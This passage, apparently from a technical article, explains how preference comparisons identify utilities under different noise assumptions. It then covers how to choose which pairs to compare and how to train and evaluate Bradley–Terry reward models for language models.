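The middle condition, called the quadruple condition, follows from rearranging an inequality. If u(A) − u(B) is at least u(C) − u(D), then u(A) − u(C) is at least u(B) − u(D). The other conditions ensure that there are enough items, without sudden jumps between them. Davidson and Marschak give a similar theorem that directly requires every pair to have a stochastic midpoint.

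Both theorems, as Davidson and Marschak state them, assume that no choice is certain. If people always chose 6 cents over 5 cents and always chose thousands of dollars over nothing, the two differences in utility would have to be equal. The assumption applies to every pair in the collection, including pairs left out of the experiment. A collection of chatbot answers ranging from excellent to gibberish would probably violate it.

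### Cauchy's equation

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves a similar result for reward models by a different route. Suppose utilities u with link F and utilities v with link G predict the same probabilities. The proof shows that the gaps in v must be a fixed multiple of the gaps in u:

- Undoing the link G shows that each gap in v is some increasing function m of the same gap in u, so v(A) − v(B) = m(u(A) − u(B)).
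- Take three responses to one prompt, and let s be the gap in u from A to B and t the gap from B to C. The gap from A to C is s + t.
- Gaps also add up in v, so the gap in v from A to C is m(s) + m(t). By the definition of m, it is also m(s + t).
- Therefore m(s + t) = m(s) + m(t), which mathematicians call Cauchy's functional equation.

Setting s equal to t gives m(2t) = 2m(t). Adding t repeatedly gives m(nt) = n·m(t) for every whole number n, and the same rule then follows for fractions. So m multiplies all these gaps by the same constant. Because m is increasing, it must multiply every gap in between by that constant too. Within a prompt, v is therefore a positive multiple of u plus a constant.

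The argument works only if the data contain enough combinations of the reward gaps s and t. Kallus's Theorem 3 requires that, for every gap s in the range of the candidate reward function and every sufficiently small gap t, some prompt has three responses whose rewards are separated by those gaps, and that all three pairs can occur in the data. Different prompts can supply different combinations because they share the same link. The data then identify the reward up to one positive scale shared by all prompts and a separate offset for each prompt, which is all Kallus needs for the policies he wants to train.

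With only two possible responses per prompt, there are no triples and the argument fails. The only remaining constraint is that swapping the responses reverses the sign of the gap. Suppose people choose the better response 73.1% of the time for one prompt and 88.1% of the time for another. The second gap is larger, but without knowing the link function we can't say whether it is twice or a hundred times as large. If a real dataset has one pair per prompt but other pairs could have been drawn, unlimited data would eventually include the necessary triples.

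### Changing the utilities or changing the differences

The phrase "monotone transformation" can refer to two different operations. Huang and colleagues apply the transformation to the utilities. When Kallus writes that his preference model is invariant to monotone transformations, he means transformations of the difference between two utilities. Cubing shows how much this matters:

| Operation | A minus B | B minus C | A minus C | Equal gaps stay equal | Gaps add up |
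|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Cube the utilities | 7 | 1 | 8 | No | Yes |
| Cube the differences | 1 | 1 | 8 | Yes | No |
| Multiply the utilities by 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

Cubing the utilities produces three valid utilities, but no single link can turn their differences into the observed probabilities. If we cube the differences instead, a link can recover the probabilities by taking the cube root first, but the cubed differences may not match any set of utilities. For example, gaps of 1, 1 and 2 become 1, 1 and 8, and no three numbers have those gaps because the first two must add up to the third. When the collection of items is rich enough, multiplying by a positive constant is the only operation on the differences that satisfies both requirements. Not knowing the link therefore loses much less information than it might seem to.

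### Noise that differs between pairs

All the results so far for noisy answers assume the same link for every pair, so they don't allow for some pairs being simply harder to compare than others. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) drops this assumption. In its framework, the perceived difference between two items varies around the true difference in utility, and the pattern of variation can differ from pair to pair.

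If the perceived difference in utility between two items varies symmetrically around the true difference, people choose the item with the higher utility more than half the time. We can therefore tell which item has the higher utility from which one people choose more often.

However, the spacing between the utilities can't be recovered. Suppose the utilities are 8, 1 and 0, and the noise scale is 7 when people compare A with B, 1 when they compare B with C, and 4 when they compare A with C. Dividing each utility gap by its noise scale gives 1, 1 and 2, which produces the original probabilities of 0.731, 0.731 and 0.881. Any utilities in the right order can produce these probabilities if we set each pair's noise scale to its utility gap divided by the log odds. Kallus makes the same point about noise whose median is zero for every pair, where any reward function that gives every difference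 the right sign fits equally well. Again, linear utilities are an exception, because the signs can be enough to fix their weights up to scale.

If the noise belongs to individual answers rather than pairs, fewer sets of utilities fit the same probabilities. Suppose each answer has an independent Gaussian error. Utilities of 2.5, 1 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce the three probabilities if the errors have standard deviations of about 1.97, 1.43 and 0.77. Utilities of 8, 1 and 0 can't, because C's error would need a negative variance. With five answers there are ten probabilities but only eight unknowns (four utilities and four noise levels, after choosing a zero and a unit), so the data restrict the spacing of the utilities further.

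Skewed noise can hide even which answer has the higher average utility. Suppose answer B always seems worth 1 to a reader. Answer A contains a joke that works on the reader only some of the time, so A seems worth 5.5 on 30% of occasions and 0.5 on the other 70%. A's average utility is 0.3 × 5.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 2, twice B's, but the reader chooses B 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would score B 0.85 higher than A. The same numbers could describe a population in which 30% of people love the joke and 70% find it mildly annoying.

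Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that choices alone reveal no preference if the noise can take any form with an average of zero. A choice probability fixes how often the perceived difference in utility is positive, but not how large it is in either direction. We can therefore make the average positive or negative by moving one side of the distribution further from zero.

In one example, a person chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a lottery ticket that pays 20 with a probability of 1 in 20. The person's attitude to risk varies uniformly over a range from one occasion to the next. They take the certain payment 60% of the time, even though the ticket's average utility is about 0.05 higher. The ticket's utility is skewed because a small change in attitude to risk affects it much more when the person is already fond of risk.

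Assumptions about noise have changed research results. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite Buschena and Zilberman's study of choices between gambles, in which the data favoured alternatives to expected utility theory when noise was assumed equal for all choices, but not when it was allowed to vary. Choices alone can't show which assumption is correct, although response times can help.

### What each assumption identifies

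The table applies when chains of comparisons connect all the items. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt has its own additive constant wherever the table lists one. Where the data identify only an order, they rank responses within a prompt but not across prompts.

| Assumption about the answers | What the data identify | What stays free | Can 8, 1, 0 replace 2, 1, 0? |
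|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | The order of the items | Any monotone transformation of the utilities | Yes |
| Noise with a known link | Every gap, in units of noise | One additive constant | No |
| Noise with an unknown link, few items | The order of the gaps | Any change of spacing that keeps this order | No, because two gaps are equal |
| Noise with an unknown link, rich collection | The ratios of the gaps | An affine transformation: one positive scale and one constant | No |
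| Symmetric noise that varies freely by pair | The order of the items | Any monotone transformation of the utilities | Yes |
| Unrestricted noise with an average of zero | Nothing about average utilities | Everything, including the order | Yes |

### Does consistency measure strength of preference?

A larger utility gap between two options means that someone chooses between them more consistently. Researchers disagree about whether consistency measures strength of preference, so even when the data identify the gaps, a gap of 2 might not mean a preference twice as strong as a gap of 1.

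The case for a connection rests on a regularity that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe as one of the most robust in psychology. When people judge which of two lights is brighter or which of two sounds is louder, they make fewer mistakes as the difference grows. The same holds for matters of taste. In a 1937 study of favourite colours, people chose more consistently between two colours when their separate ratings of them were further apart.

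In 1951, Mosteller and Nogee found that people choosing between gambles picked the better option more often as the utility difference grew. They estimated the utilities from gambles that people accepted about half the time, then looked for the pattern in the remaining choices. The finding isn't circular, because the estimates didn't use those choices.

Baccelli and Mongin argue that choice probabilities don't measure strength of preference. Their main objection is that the theorems start from conditions on how often people choose each item, none of which involves strength. Calling the resulting gaps in utility "strength of preference" therefore adds an interpretation that isn't in the mathematics. They add that theories of random choice were developed to describe people who have no stable ranking or who make mistakes in acting on one. They think it would be odd to credit such people with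 a precise ranking of how much more they like one thing than another.

Another example comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. A boy slightly prefers a pony to an ordinary bicycle, and a better bicycle to the pony, but finds both choices hard. He takes the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If a slight preference means choosing that option 55% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that he chooses the better bicycle over the ordinary one only 60% of the time. A steeper link function could fit these three choices, but not a longer series of bicycles, each plainly better than the last and each hard to compare with the pony.

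The example is a problem for using one link for all pairs, and a researcher could detect it by checking whether the odds multiply. It also shows how a weak preference can produce consistent choices. The two bicycles are so similar that they are easy to compare, as are $10.01 and $10.00.

The experiments show that people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger, at least among items of a similar kind. They don't show that equal gaps in a fitted utility correspond to equally strong preferences. That would be true only if pairs were equally easy to compare. Baccelli and Mongin think a researcher could still learn strength of preference from choices by asking which of two exchanges a person would rather make, because that question is directly about differences.

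## Choosing which pairs to compare

With unlimited comparisons, any choice of pairs works as long as chains of comparisons connect all the items. Real projects have a limited number of answers, so the choice of pairs determines how much those answers reveal about the utility function.

### Ranking a list and training a reward model

Estimating a separate utility for each of N items from random noisy comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N answers, according to Sun and colleagues, and the best known methods need about N log³ N. Even sorting a list with error-free answers takes about N log N comparisons on average. For the 130 chatbots in the public arena described earlier, N log N is roughly 900 and N log³ N is roughly 45,000, ignoring constant factors. The arena has 1.7 million comparisons, or more than 26,000 per chatbot, so a leaderboard doesn't need a network.

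In reward modelling, a dataset of 10,000 pairs typically contains 20,000 responses, each compared once. If every response had its own free utility, the best fit to a single comparison would put an infinite gap between the two utilities. A network can do better only because it scores responses by their features, so one comparison also affects its scores for similar responses. The features usually come from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text.

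Sun and colleagues prove that the network's utility gaps approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, provided that utility varies smoothly with the embedding and few comparisons have near-certain outcomes. The guarantee is weak for long embeddings. If an embedding has 2,000 numbers and utility isn't unusually smooth, halving the main term of their error bound takes about 2^1,000 times as much data. Networks clearly learn faster than that, presumably because utility depends on far fewer than 2,000 independent features.

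Someone who can design the pairs may need few comparisons. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of accuracy and brevity, with weights that add up to 1. Comparing two responses that would tie if accuracy had a weight of 0.5 shows which side of 0.5 the weight is on. Ten such comparisons, each halving the remaining range, narrow the range to a width of about 0.001. Ge and colleagues prove that with m features and no noise, about m log(√m/ε) well-chosen comparisons locate the weights to within ε.

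This method always asks about near-ties, where noisy answers are least reliable. Ge and colleagues address this by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. The number of repeats needed grows as 1/(p − 0.5)², where p is the chance of a correct answer. Questions that people get right 55% of the time therefore need 25 times as many repeats as questions they get right 75% of the time.

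### Close pairs and distant pairs

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the utility gap estimated from n answers about one pair has a standard error of about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing the better item. The Fisher information that one answer gives about the gap is p(1 − p), which is largest when people are evenly split.

| Utility gap | How often people choose the worse item | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
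|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 400 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 510 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 950 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 5,700 |
| 6 | 0.25% | 40,500 |

Pairs of items with similar utilities are the best for measuring the gap between them, but a single answer often gets their order wrong. When the answer is nearly certain, it almost always gives the right order but provides little information about the size of the gap. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare such a pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability.

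When a network scores answers by their features, comparing two answers with identical features gives no information about how much any feature matters, even though people split evenly between them. The closest pairs are therefore not the best ones to compare. The information about a feature's weight is p(1 − p) times the square of the difference in that feature, where p is the probability that people choose the better answer. With a single feature, moving the two answers further apart increases the squared difference but decreases p(1 − p). The product peaks at a utility gap of about 2.4, where people choose the better answer 92% of the time. A gap of 1 gives 45% as much information as the peak, and a gap of 6 gives 20%.

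### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues use two quantities to describe how easily a network can learn the right order. One is the margin, the difference between the utilities of the two items in a pair. If the network's estimate of this difference is off by less than the margin, the network still orders the items correctly. For example, an error of 0.8 can reverse the order when the margin is 0.5 but not when it is 1.

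The other quantity, connectivity, describes how well the compared pairs cover the responses on which the network will be tested. To calculate it:

- Take two scoring functions that the network could represent, and find the gap that each assigns to every compared pair.
- Average the squared difference between the two functions' gaps.
- Divide by the variance of the difference between their scores, taken across test responses to the same prompt.
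- Repeat for every two functions the network could represent. The smallest ratio is the connectivity.

Suppose two utility functions agree on answers A and B but differ by 1 on C, and the test uses all three equally often. The variance of the difference between the functions is then 2/9. If half the comparisons are between A and B and half between B and C, the functions' mean squared disagreement about the utility gap within a pair is 0.5, which is 2.25 times the variance. This ratio falls to 0.045 if only 1% of the comparisons involve C, and to zero if none do. It is also zero whenever no comparisons connect two groups of items and the functions differ only by a constant within each group.

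Their accuracy bound combines the two quantities. For any threshold k, the share of test pairs that the network orders correctly is at least the share with margins of k or more, minus a penalty for estimation error. The penalty shrinks with more data, higher connectivity or a larger k, and grows with the network's flexibility. But a larger k also leaves fewer pairs above the threshold, so the bound uses the k that gives the highest guaranteed accuracy. The penalty includes an unspecified constant, so the bound shows which factors improve accuracy but doesn't predict its value.

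Pukdee and colleagues tested this on 16 artificial items with known utilities between −1 and 1. In one experiment, they kept the items in the same order but spaced their utilities evenly, which made every margin at least 0.125. Networks trained on comparisons simulated from the new utilities put more pairs in the right order, especially when data was scarce. Most of the improvement came from pairs that had originally been very close. A developer can't respace people's utilities. The test also counted only correct orderings, so it doesn't show whether the networks learned the spacing.

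In another experiment, the researchers kept the utilities fixed and changed which items appeared as losers. "Easy negatives" are losing items with low utility, and "hard negatives" are those with high utility. At the hardest setting, an item with a utility 0.5 higher than another's was about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn as the loser, so a few items appeared in most of the comparisons. Both extremes lowered connectivity, and accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low. High connectivity wasn't enough for good accuracy, though. Choosing losers specifically to raise connectivity improved accuracy only if the margins were already large relative to the noise.

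They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, using embeddings from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They tested all four on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, with another reward model supplying the correct answers.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.77 | 3.30 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.53 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
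| SHP | 8.83 | 15.14 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.26 | 8.96 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but beats the two datasets that focus on safety. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback has a larger margin than SHP and does best, though it also has the advantage of matching the test. The safety datasets fit the pattern less well, because PKU-SafeRLHF has a smaller margin and lower connectivity than HH-RLHF but is slightly more accurate. That difference in accuracy is small enough to be chance.

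The margins in the table come from the trained models' scores. A gap of 10 would mean that people choose the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons, but real annotators are far less consistent than that. The margins therefore can't directly measure people's utilities in units of noise.

### Comparing responses to different prompts

Sun and colleagues argue that annotators can also compare responses to different prompts, and that pairing responses at random across prompts can produce more accurate labels.

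The theorem assumes that the utilities of responses to each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution with the same shape for every prompt, though its centre and width can vary. It also assumes that annotators become more accurate as the utility gap grows, with diminishing returns. Under these conditions, comparisons across prompts are on average at least as accurate as comparisons within a prompt, because some prompts get better responses than others, which adds to the typical gap between responses to different prompts.

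For example, suppose the gaps between responses to the same prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit of noise. Annotators then choose the better response 67.5% of the time. If differences between prompts double the variance of the gaps, accuracy rises to 72.5%. (Sun and colleagues give the 67.5% figure for individual utilities with a standard deviation of 1, but the difference between two such utilities varies more, so their formula gives about 72.5%.)

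In their experiments, reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons picked better responses than those trained on as many same-prompt comparisons. The benefit depended on how much the responses to each prompt differed. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. When they paired the best response with the worst, cross-prompt pairs made little difference. Responses paired at random differed about as little as the middle-ranked ones.

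However, a reward model supplied the labels in these experiments, with errors that depended only on the utility gap. For the same gap, the error rate was the same for a poem about autumn and an answer to a tax question as for two poems. People probably find the poem and the tax answer harder to compare. They may also interpret "Which is better?" differently, since some might choose the response that serves its own prompt better and others the one they would rather have.

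The benefit would disappear if people found cross-prompt comparisons modestly harder to judge. In the example above, cross-prompt gaps have twice the variance, so their standard deviation is about 1.41 times as large. If people's judgements are also 1.41 times as noisy across prompts, accuracy falls back to 67.5%. Simulated labels can't show whether real annotators' noise is above or below that threshold. Cross-prompt answers carry information about the prompt offset that same-prompt answers lack, but if the two kinds of answer have different noise scales, they measure utility in different units.

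### Asking where plausible models disagree

Active selection uses the answers collected so far to choose the next question. Huang and colleagues train a version of the shared-weight network that keeps a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. They draw several sets of weights from this range and calculate the probability p that each assigns to a possible answer. The value of asking about a pair is then

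information = h(average of p) − average of h(p),

where h(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) measures in bits how unpredictable an answer is. The first term is the unpredictability of the answer when we don't know which version of the network is right. The second is the unpredictability that would remain if we did know. Their difference, called mutual information, is how much we can expect the answer to tell us about which version is right.

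Suppose two versions are equally plausible. One gives answers A, B and C utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the other gives them 8, 1 and 0.

| Pair | First version | Second version | Unpredictability of the answer | Information about which version is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 73.1% for A | 99.9% for A | 0.57 bits | 0.15 bits |
| A or C | 88.1% for A | 99.97% for A | 0.33 bits | 0.06 bits |
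| B or C | 73.1% for B | 73.1% for B | 0.84 bits | 0 bits |

The best pair to compare is A and B. A rule that picks the pair with the least predictable answer would select B and C instead, but the two versions make exactly the same prediction for that pair, so the answer can't help distinguish them.

Huang and colleagues tested this method on eight people. Each person answered 25 selected questions about each of three mathematical functions. The main experiments didn't include randomly chosen questions for comparison, so they don't show how much selecting the questions contributed.

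### Recent results on active selection

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules for reward models, using three language models and two datasets with simulated labels. D-optimal design, a method from classical statistics, performed best. It looks for a batch of pairs whose combined Fisher information about the weights in the network's last layer has the largest determinant. The determinant is large only when the batch covers many different combinations of features, so the method avoids repeating nearly the same comparison. It also avoids pairs whose outcome the network can already predict with near certainty. Smaller batches and more frequent retraining improved performance further.

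D-optimal design can select a pair whose order is already clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, propose a rule that subtracts the size of the estimated utility gap from its margin of error and selects the pair with the largest result. A pair with an estimated gap of 3 and a margin of error of 2 scores −1, which means its order is already clear. A pair with a gap of 0.5 and a margin of 1 scores 0.5, so the rule selects it next.

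They analyse a case with d separate features, where one utility gap is a small number ε and the rest equal 1. Spreading questions evenly takes on the order of d/ε² answers, while their rule takes about d + 1/ε². With 100 features and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 answers versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. On Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, the rule predicted held-out choices better than random selection, D-optimal design and three other methods. In a separate simulation, asking about the closest pairs did worst, because those pairs all tested the same combination of features and left the others poorly measured.

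Zhao and Jun's rule is designed to learn the order, so it stops selecting a pair once the better item is clear, even if the size of the gap is still very uncertain. In the example, utilities of 2, 1, 0 and 8, 1, 0 give the same order, so only someone who needs the spacing has a reason to distinguish them.

Other results favour pairs that are far apart. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated responses to each prompt with 30 language models and chose pairs with large predicted differences in quality. Their method matched or beat standard ways of building datasets with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. It also outperformed rules that chose the most uncertain pairs, both for training reward models and for fine-tuning language models directly.

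This seems to conflict with Zhao and Jun's advice, but they were choosing which prompts to ask about, with one fixed pair of responses per prompt. Melikidze and colleagues asked about every prompt and chose which two of its 30 responses to compare. With only one label per prompt, a large gap between the two responses makes that label more reliable, and the responses probably also differ in more features. A large language model gave the labels, so the savings might be different with human annotators.

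*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows that when a language model judges the pairs, its biases can balance out over an ordinary sample but not over an actively selected one. For instance, a judge might overrate formal answers to casual questions and underrate them for technical ones. If the selection rule mostly picks casual questions, the reward model will learn that people like formality.

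## Building and training the network

Once people have made their comparisons, the steps for training a network on them are the same for molecules, car wheels and chatbot answers:

1. Turn each item into a list of numbers, such as a molecule's properties or the pixels of an image.
2. Record each comparison as a winner and a loser, and set some comparisons aside for checking.
3. Build one network, g, that takes a single item and returns a single number.
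4. Run g on the winner and on the loser, subtract the loser's score from the winner's, and put the difference through the sigmoid. The result is the probability that the network gave to the choice the person made.
5. Adjust the weights of g to raise that probability. Do this for every comparison, usually in small batches.
6. Repeat until predictions for the comparisons set aside stop improving.
7. Discard the subtraction and the sigmoid, and use g alone to score items.

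The number in step 3 should have no upper or lower limit if the gaps between scores matter. Bertram and colleagues trained a network on people's card choices in Magic: The Gathering drafts, and its last layer kept every score between −1 and 1. The largest possible gap was therefore 2, so the network could never give a choice a probability above 88%. Scores in this range can still rank cards, but they compress the gaps between very good and very bad ones. Players' actual preferences can be much more lopsided, as they took the least popular card as their first pick only about once in every 100,000 times it was offered.

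### Why each item needs its own score

A network that takes both items at once can make different predictions depending on which item comes first. Suppose each item has one feature, x. The simplest such network calculates the log odds that the first item wins as a weighted sum, for example 1·x(first) − 0.8·x(second) + 0.1. If x is 2 for answer A and 1 for answer B, the log odds are 1.3 when A comes first, so the network predicts that people choose A 79% of the time. When B comes first, the log odds for B are −0.5, so the network predicts that people choose A only 62% of the time.

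The contradiction disappears for every pair only if the second weight is the negative of the first and the constant is zero. The formula is then w·x(first) − w·x(second), which is a shared-weight network. Subtraction alone isn't enough, because if different networks scored the two items, an item's score would still depend on its position.

A larger network that takes both items can avoid the contradiction in another way. We can run it in both orders and subtract one output from the other, so that swapping the items only flips the sign. But its outputs could still be 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and −1 for A over C, which is a cycle. For a utility to exist, the third output must be the sum of the other two. Shared weights guarantee this because g(B) cancels:

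(g(A) − g(B)) + (g(B) − g(C)) = g(A) − g(C)

We could still extract a score from the larger network by averaging A's predicted chance of winning against many other items, but the score would depend on which items we included.

### The loss and its gradient

If p is the probability that the network gave to the choice a person made, the loss for that comparison is

loss = −log(p), where p = sigmoid(g(winner) − g(loser)).

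Programmers often write this as the cross-entropy, −y·log(q) − (1 − y)·log(1 − q), where q is the predicted probability that the first item wins, and y is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. One of the two terms is always zero, so both formulas give the same number.

The derivative of −log(sigmoid(t)) is −(1 − sigmoid(t)). The loss therefore falls at a rate of 1 − p whether the winner's score rises or the loser's score falls, so training pushes the two scores apart.

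To work through one update, suppose each item has its own weight, which is also its score. This is a linear scorer on one-hot features, which are lists of zeros with a single 1 marking the item. The winner scores 0.2 and the loser 0.5, so the network ranks them in the wrong order. It gives the person's choice a probability of sigmoid(−0.3), or 0.426, so the gradient for each score has size 1 − 0.426 = 0.574. With a step size of 0.5, the winner's score rises by 0.287 and the loser's falls by the same amount.

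| | Winner's score | Loser's score | Difference | Probability of the choice made | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.426 | 0.854 |
| After | 0.487 | 0.213 | 0.274 | 0.568 | 0.565 |

The two scores add up to 0.7 before and after the update. Updates like this never change the total, however many comparisons we use, so the starting weights determine the overall level of the scores.

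The more surprising the choice was, the larger the push. It is 0.5 when the scores are tied, 0.12 when the winner is ahead by 2, and 0.88 when the winner is behind by 2. The strongest pushes come from pairs that the network scores far apart in the wrong order, including any that someone mislabelled. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the push as largest for pairs with similar scores, which is true only among pairs that the network already scores in the right order.

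Comparisons that push in opposite directions determine the size of the gaps. If people choose A over B 73.1% of the time, 73.1% of the comparisons push A up with a force of 1 − p, where p is now the predicted probability of A, and 26.9% push A down with a force of p. The two cancel when p is 0.731, which corresponds to a gap of 1. If nobody ever chose B, no comparisons would push A down and the gap would keep growing.

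If each item has separate weights, the network learns nothing about new items. Suppose instead that g is a weighted sum of accuracy and brevity, with both weights starting at 0. A person prefers an answer with accuracy 0.9 and brevity 0.3 to one with accuracy 0.5 and brevity 0.7. Each weight changes by the step size times the push times the difference in that feature, so the weights become 0.1 and −0.1. An answer that nobody has compared, with accuracy 0.8 and brevity 0.4, now scores 0.04 instead of 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that this is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. A neural network uses the same loss but also learns which features to calculate.

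### A small network for expert knowledge

The network that Huang and colleagues built in 2022 passes an item's features through a layer of 100 units and then a layer of 10, each followed by tanh, an S-shaped function. The second layer feeds into a single output. Each weight has a mean and a spread, which define the range of plausible weights mentioned earlier. The loss is the cross-entropy plus a penalty for moving the weights far from their starting distribution. For the accuracy tests below, the researchers trained the network on two comparisons at a time and went through the data 20 times.

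They began with functions of a single variable, where they could plot the result. Each training comparison gave only which of two points had the higher value, and the answers contained no errors. They trained the network on 10, 20 and 50 comparisons and report that by 50 it had learned the order of the points. Because the answers never conflicted, the comparisons couldn't have shown how far apart the points' values were.

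They then turned three datasets of measured values into comparisons by checking which of two items had the higher value. The baseline was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates an item's utility from its similarity to other items. The table shows how many of 1,000 test pairs each method ordered correctly, averaged over 20 runs.

| Dataset | Items | Features | Comparisons | Gaussian process | Shared-weight network |
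|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware | 209 | 6 | 50 | 67.3% | 81.1% |
| | | | 100 | 69.5% | 84.4% |
| Boston housing | 506 | 13 | 50 | 67.4% | 83.4% |
| | | | 100 | 69.3% | 85.9% |
| Pyrimidine compounds | 74 | 27 | 50 | 71.0% | 79.6% |
| | | | 100 | 79.3% | 86.6% |

The network scores highest in every row, by 7 to 17 percentage points. The published standard deviations for the housing and pyrimidine data are identical to the last digit, which looks like a copying error, so the averages are more trustworthy than the standard deviations. Each method also selected its own questions, so part of the network's advantage may come from better questions. Because there are only 74 pyrimidine compounds, most test pairs were probably new pairings of compounds already used in training.

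The network was also about 20 times faster, taking 40 to 57 seconds while the Gaussian process took 15 to 17 minutes. Exact Gaussian process inference inverts a matrix, which takes eight times as much computation when the data doubles. *Deep Gaussian Processes for Preference Learning* also uses shared-weight networks to avoid this growth in computation, and achieves accuracy competitive with existing methods on two benchmark datasets.

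In the test with eight people, each person studied plots of a function of two variables for two minutes, then judged from memory which of two points had the higher value. Individual scores ranged from 52% to 88% correct and averaged 71.5%, 70% and 76.5% for the three functions. Although about a quarter of the answers were wrong, the trained network helped a search algorithm find the lowest point of each function sooner.

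The network's scores had no usable scale for that search, so Huang and colleagues kept the hidden layers and added a new output layer, which learned the scale from actual measurements of the function. In simulations, experts who were right only half the time made the search worse. Asking only 10 questions also made it worse, perhaps because the network overfitted to so few answers. The human test shows that imperfect comparisons can speed up a search, but Huang and colleagues didn't check whether the network's scores matched the people's beliefs.

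Shin, Lee and Kang (2024) later applied the design to personal taste in *Learning Design Preferences through Design Feature Extraction and Weighted Ensemble*. They trained shared-weight networks to predict which of two car wheels a person would choose. Few people will answer enough questions to train a network from scratch, so the researchers started from a network that had already learned to summarise a wheel's shape in ten numbers, and gave weight to the preferences of people with similar taste. They removed the final sigmoid to get each person's utility for any wheel.

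### From a small network to a language model

Developers of reward models take the idea of starting from a trained network much further. They replace a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, called a scalar head, as in InstructGPT.

The language model reads the prompt and one response as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token it computes a list of numbers known as a hidden state, which can depend only on the text up to that point. Only the hidden state at the last token can therefore reflect the whole response. The scalar head multiplies this list by a list of weights and adds a constant:

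reward = w·h(last token) + b

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that the standard recipe applies the loss only at the final token and discards the outputs at all the others. For a model such as LLaMA 7B, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the head adds 4,096 weights and a constant b to a model that already has about 7 billion parameters. The constant is the same for both responses and cancels when we subtract their scores, so the comparison loss has no effect on it.

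The model then reads the same prompt with the other response, and training uses the same loss as before.

Bertram and colleagues needed similar context, because a card's value depends on which cards the player already holds. One of their networks scored the whole collection with each candidate card added. They trained it on about 174 million pairs, and it predicted players' picks more accurately than the best earlier program, which was right 48.7% of the time. A version that instead measured how well each candidate fitted the existing collection was more accurate still.

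### How developers train leading reward models

The best-documented recent example is a family of eight reward models from Skywork AI, the largest of which have 8 billion parameters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained them with the plain Bradley–Terry loss on 26 million comparisons (*Skywork-Reward-V2*, 2025). Increasing the batch from 256 to 10,240 comparisons per update didn't change the final accuracy but reduced computation by about 35%.

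Most of their improvement came from the data. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to an early version gave no improvement, while training on about 290,000 checked ones was enough to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Careful human work mattered most, raising the average benchmark score by 3.2 points when annotators had guidelines for each question and tools such as search engines. When they saw only the conversation and two responses, the gain was 0.4 points. Changing the loss seems to help less. Among reward models built on the same 27-billion-parameter language model, the original did better on average than every variant with a modified loss.

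Filtering the comparisons can also change what the scores mean. In the large automated stage, the Skywork team kept a comparison if their current reward model ranked the pair the same way, and used language models to judge the rest. This removes many labelling errors, but it can also remove honest disagreement, which determines the size of the gap between two scores. If people choose A over B 73.1% of the time and filtering deletes half of the choices for B, the odds double and the fitted gap grows from 1 to 1.69, although A still scores higher.

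Developers disagree about how many times to go through the data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that one pass worked best for a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained in batches of 256 comparisons. *CRISP* (2026) used two passes for much smaller models, with batches of 32. One pass has been the usual advice because reward models overfit easily. But Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) varied the settings systematically in *RewardBench 2*, and eight of their 18 best models had gone through the data twice. They also found that the starting model can matter more than size. On mathematics, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat others built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

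### How accurate reward models are

In the RewardBench 2 test, a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.1%. It was much better at recognising safe responses (96.7%) than at checking whether responses followed precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u" (66.3%).

The main competitors are generative judges, language models that write an assessment before giving a verdict. *Skill-RM* (2026) compares the two kinds on RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. RM-Bench tests whether writing style misleads a model, and JudgeBench has difficult questions. The table adds an experimental Skywork model trained partly on pairs that the filter had rejected, with their labels reversed.

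| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | Scalar head | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 74.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | Scalar head | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 85.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, with reversed pairs | Scalar head | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 | 88.6 |
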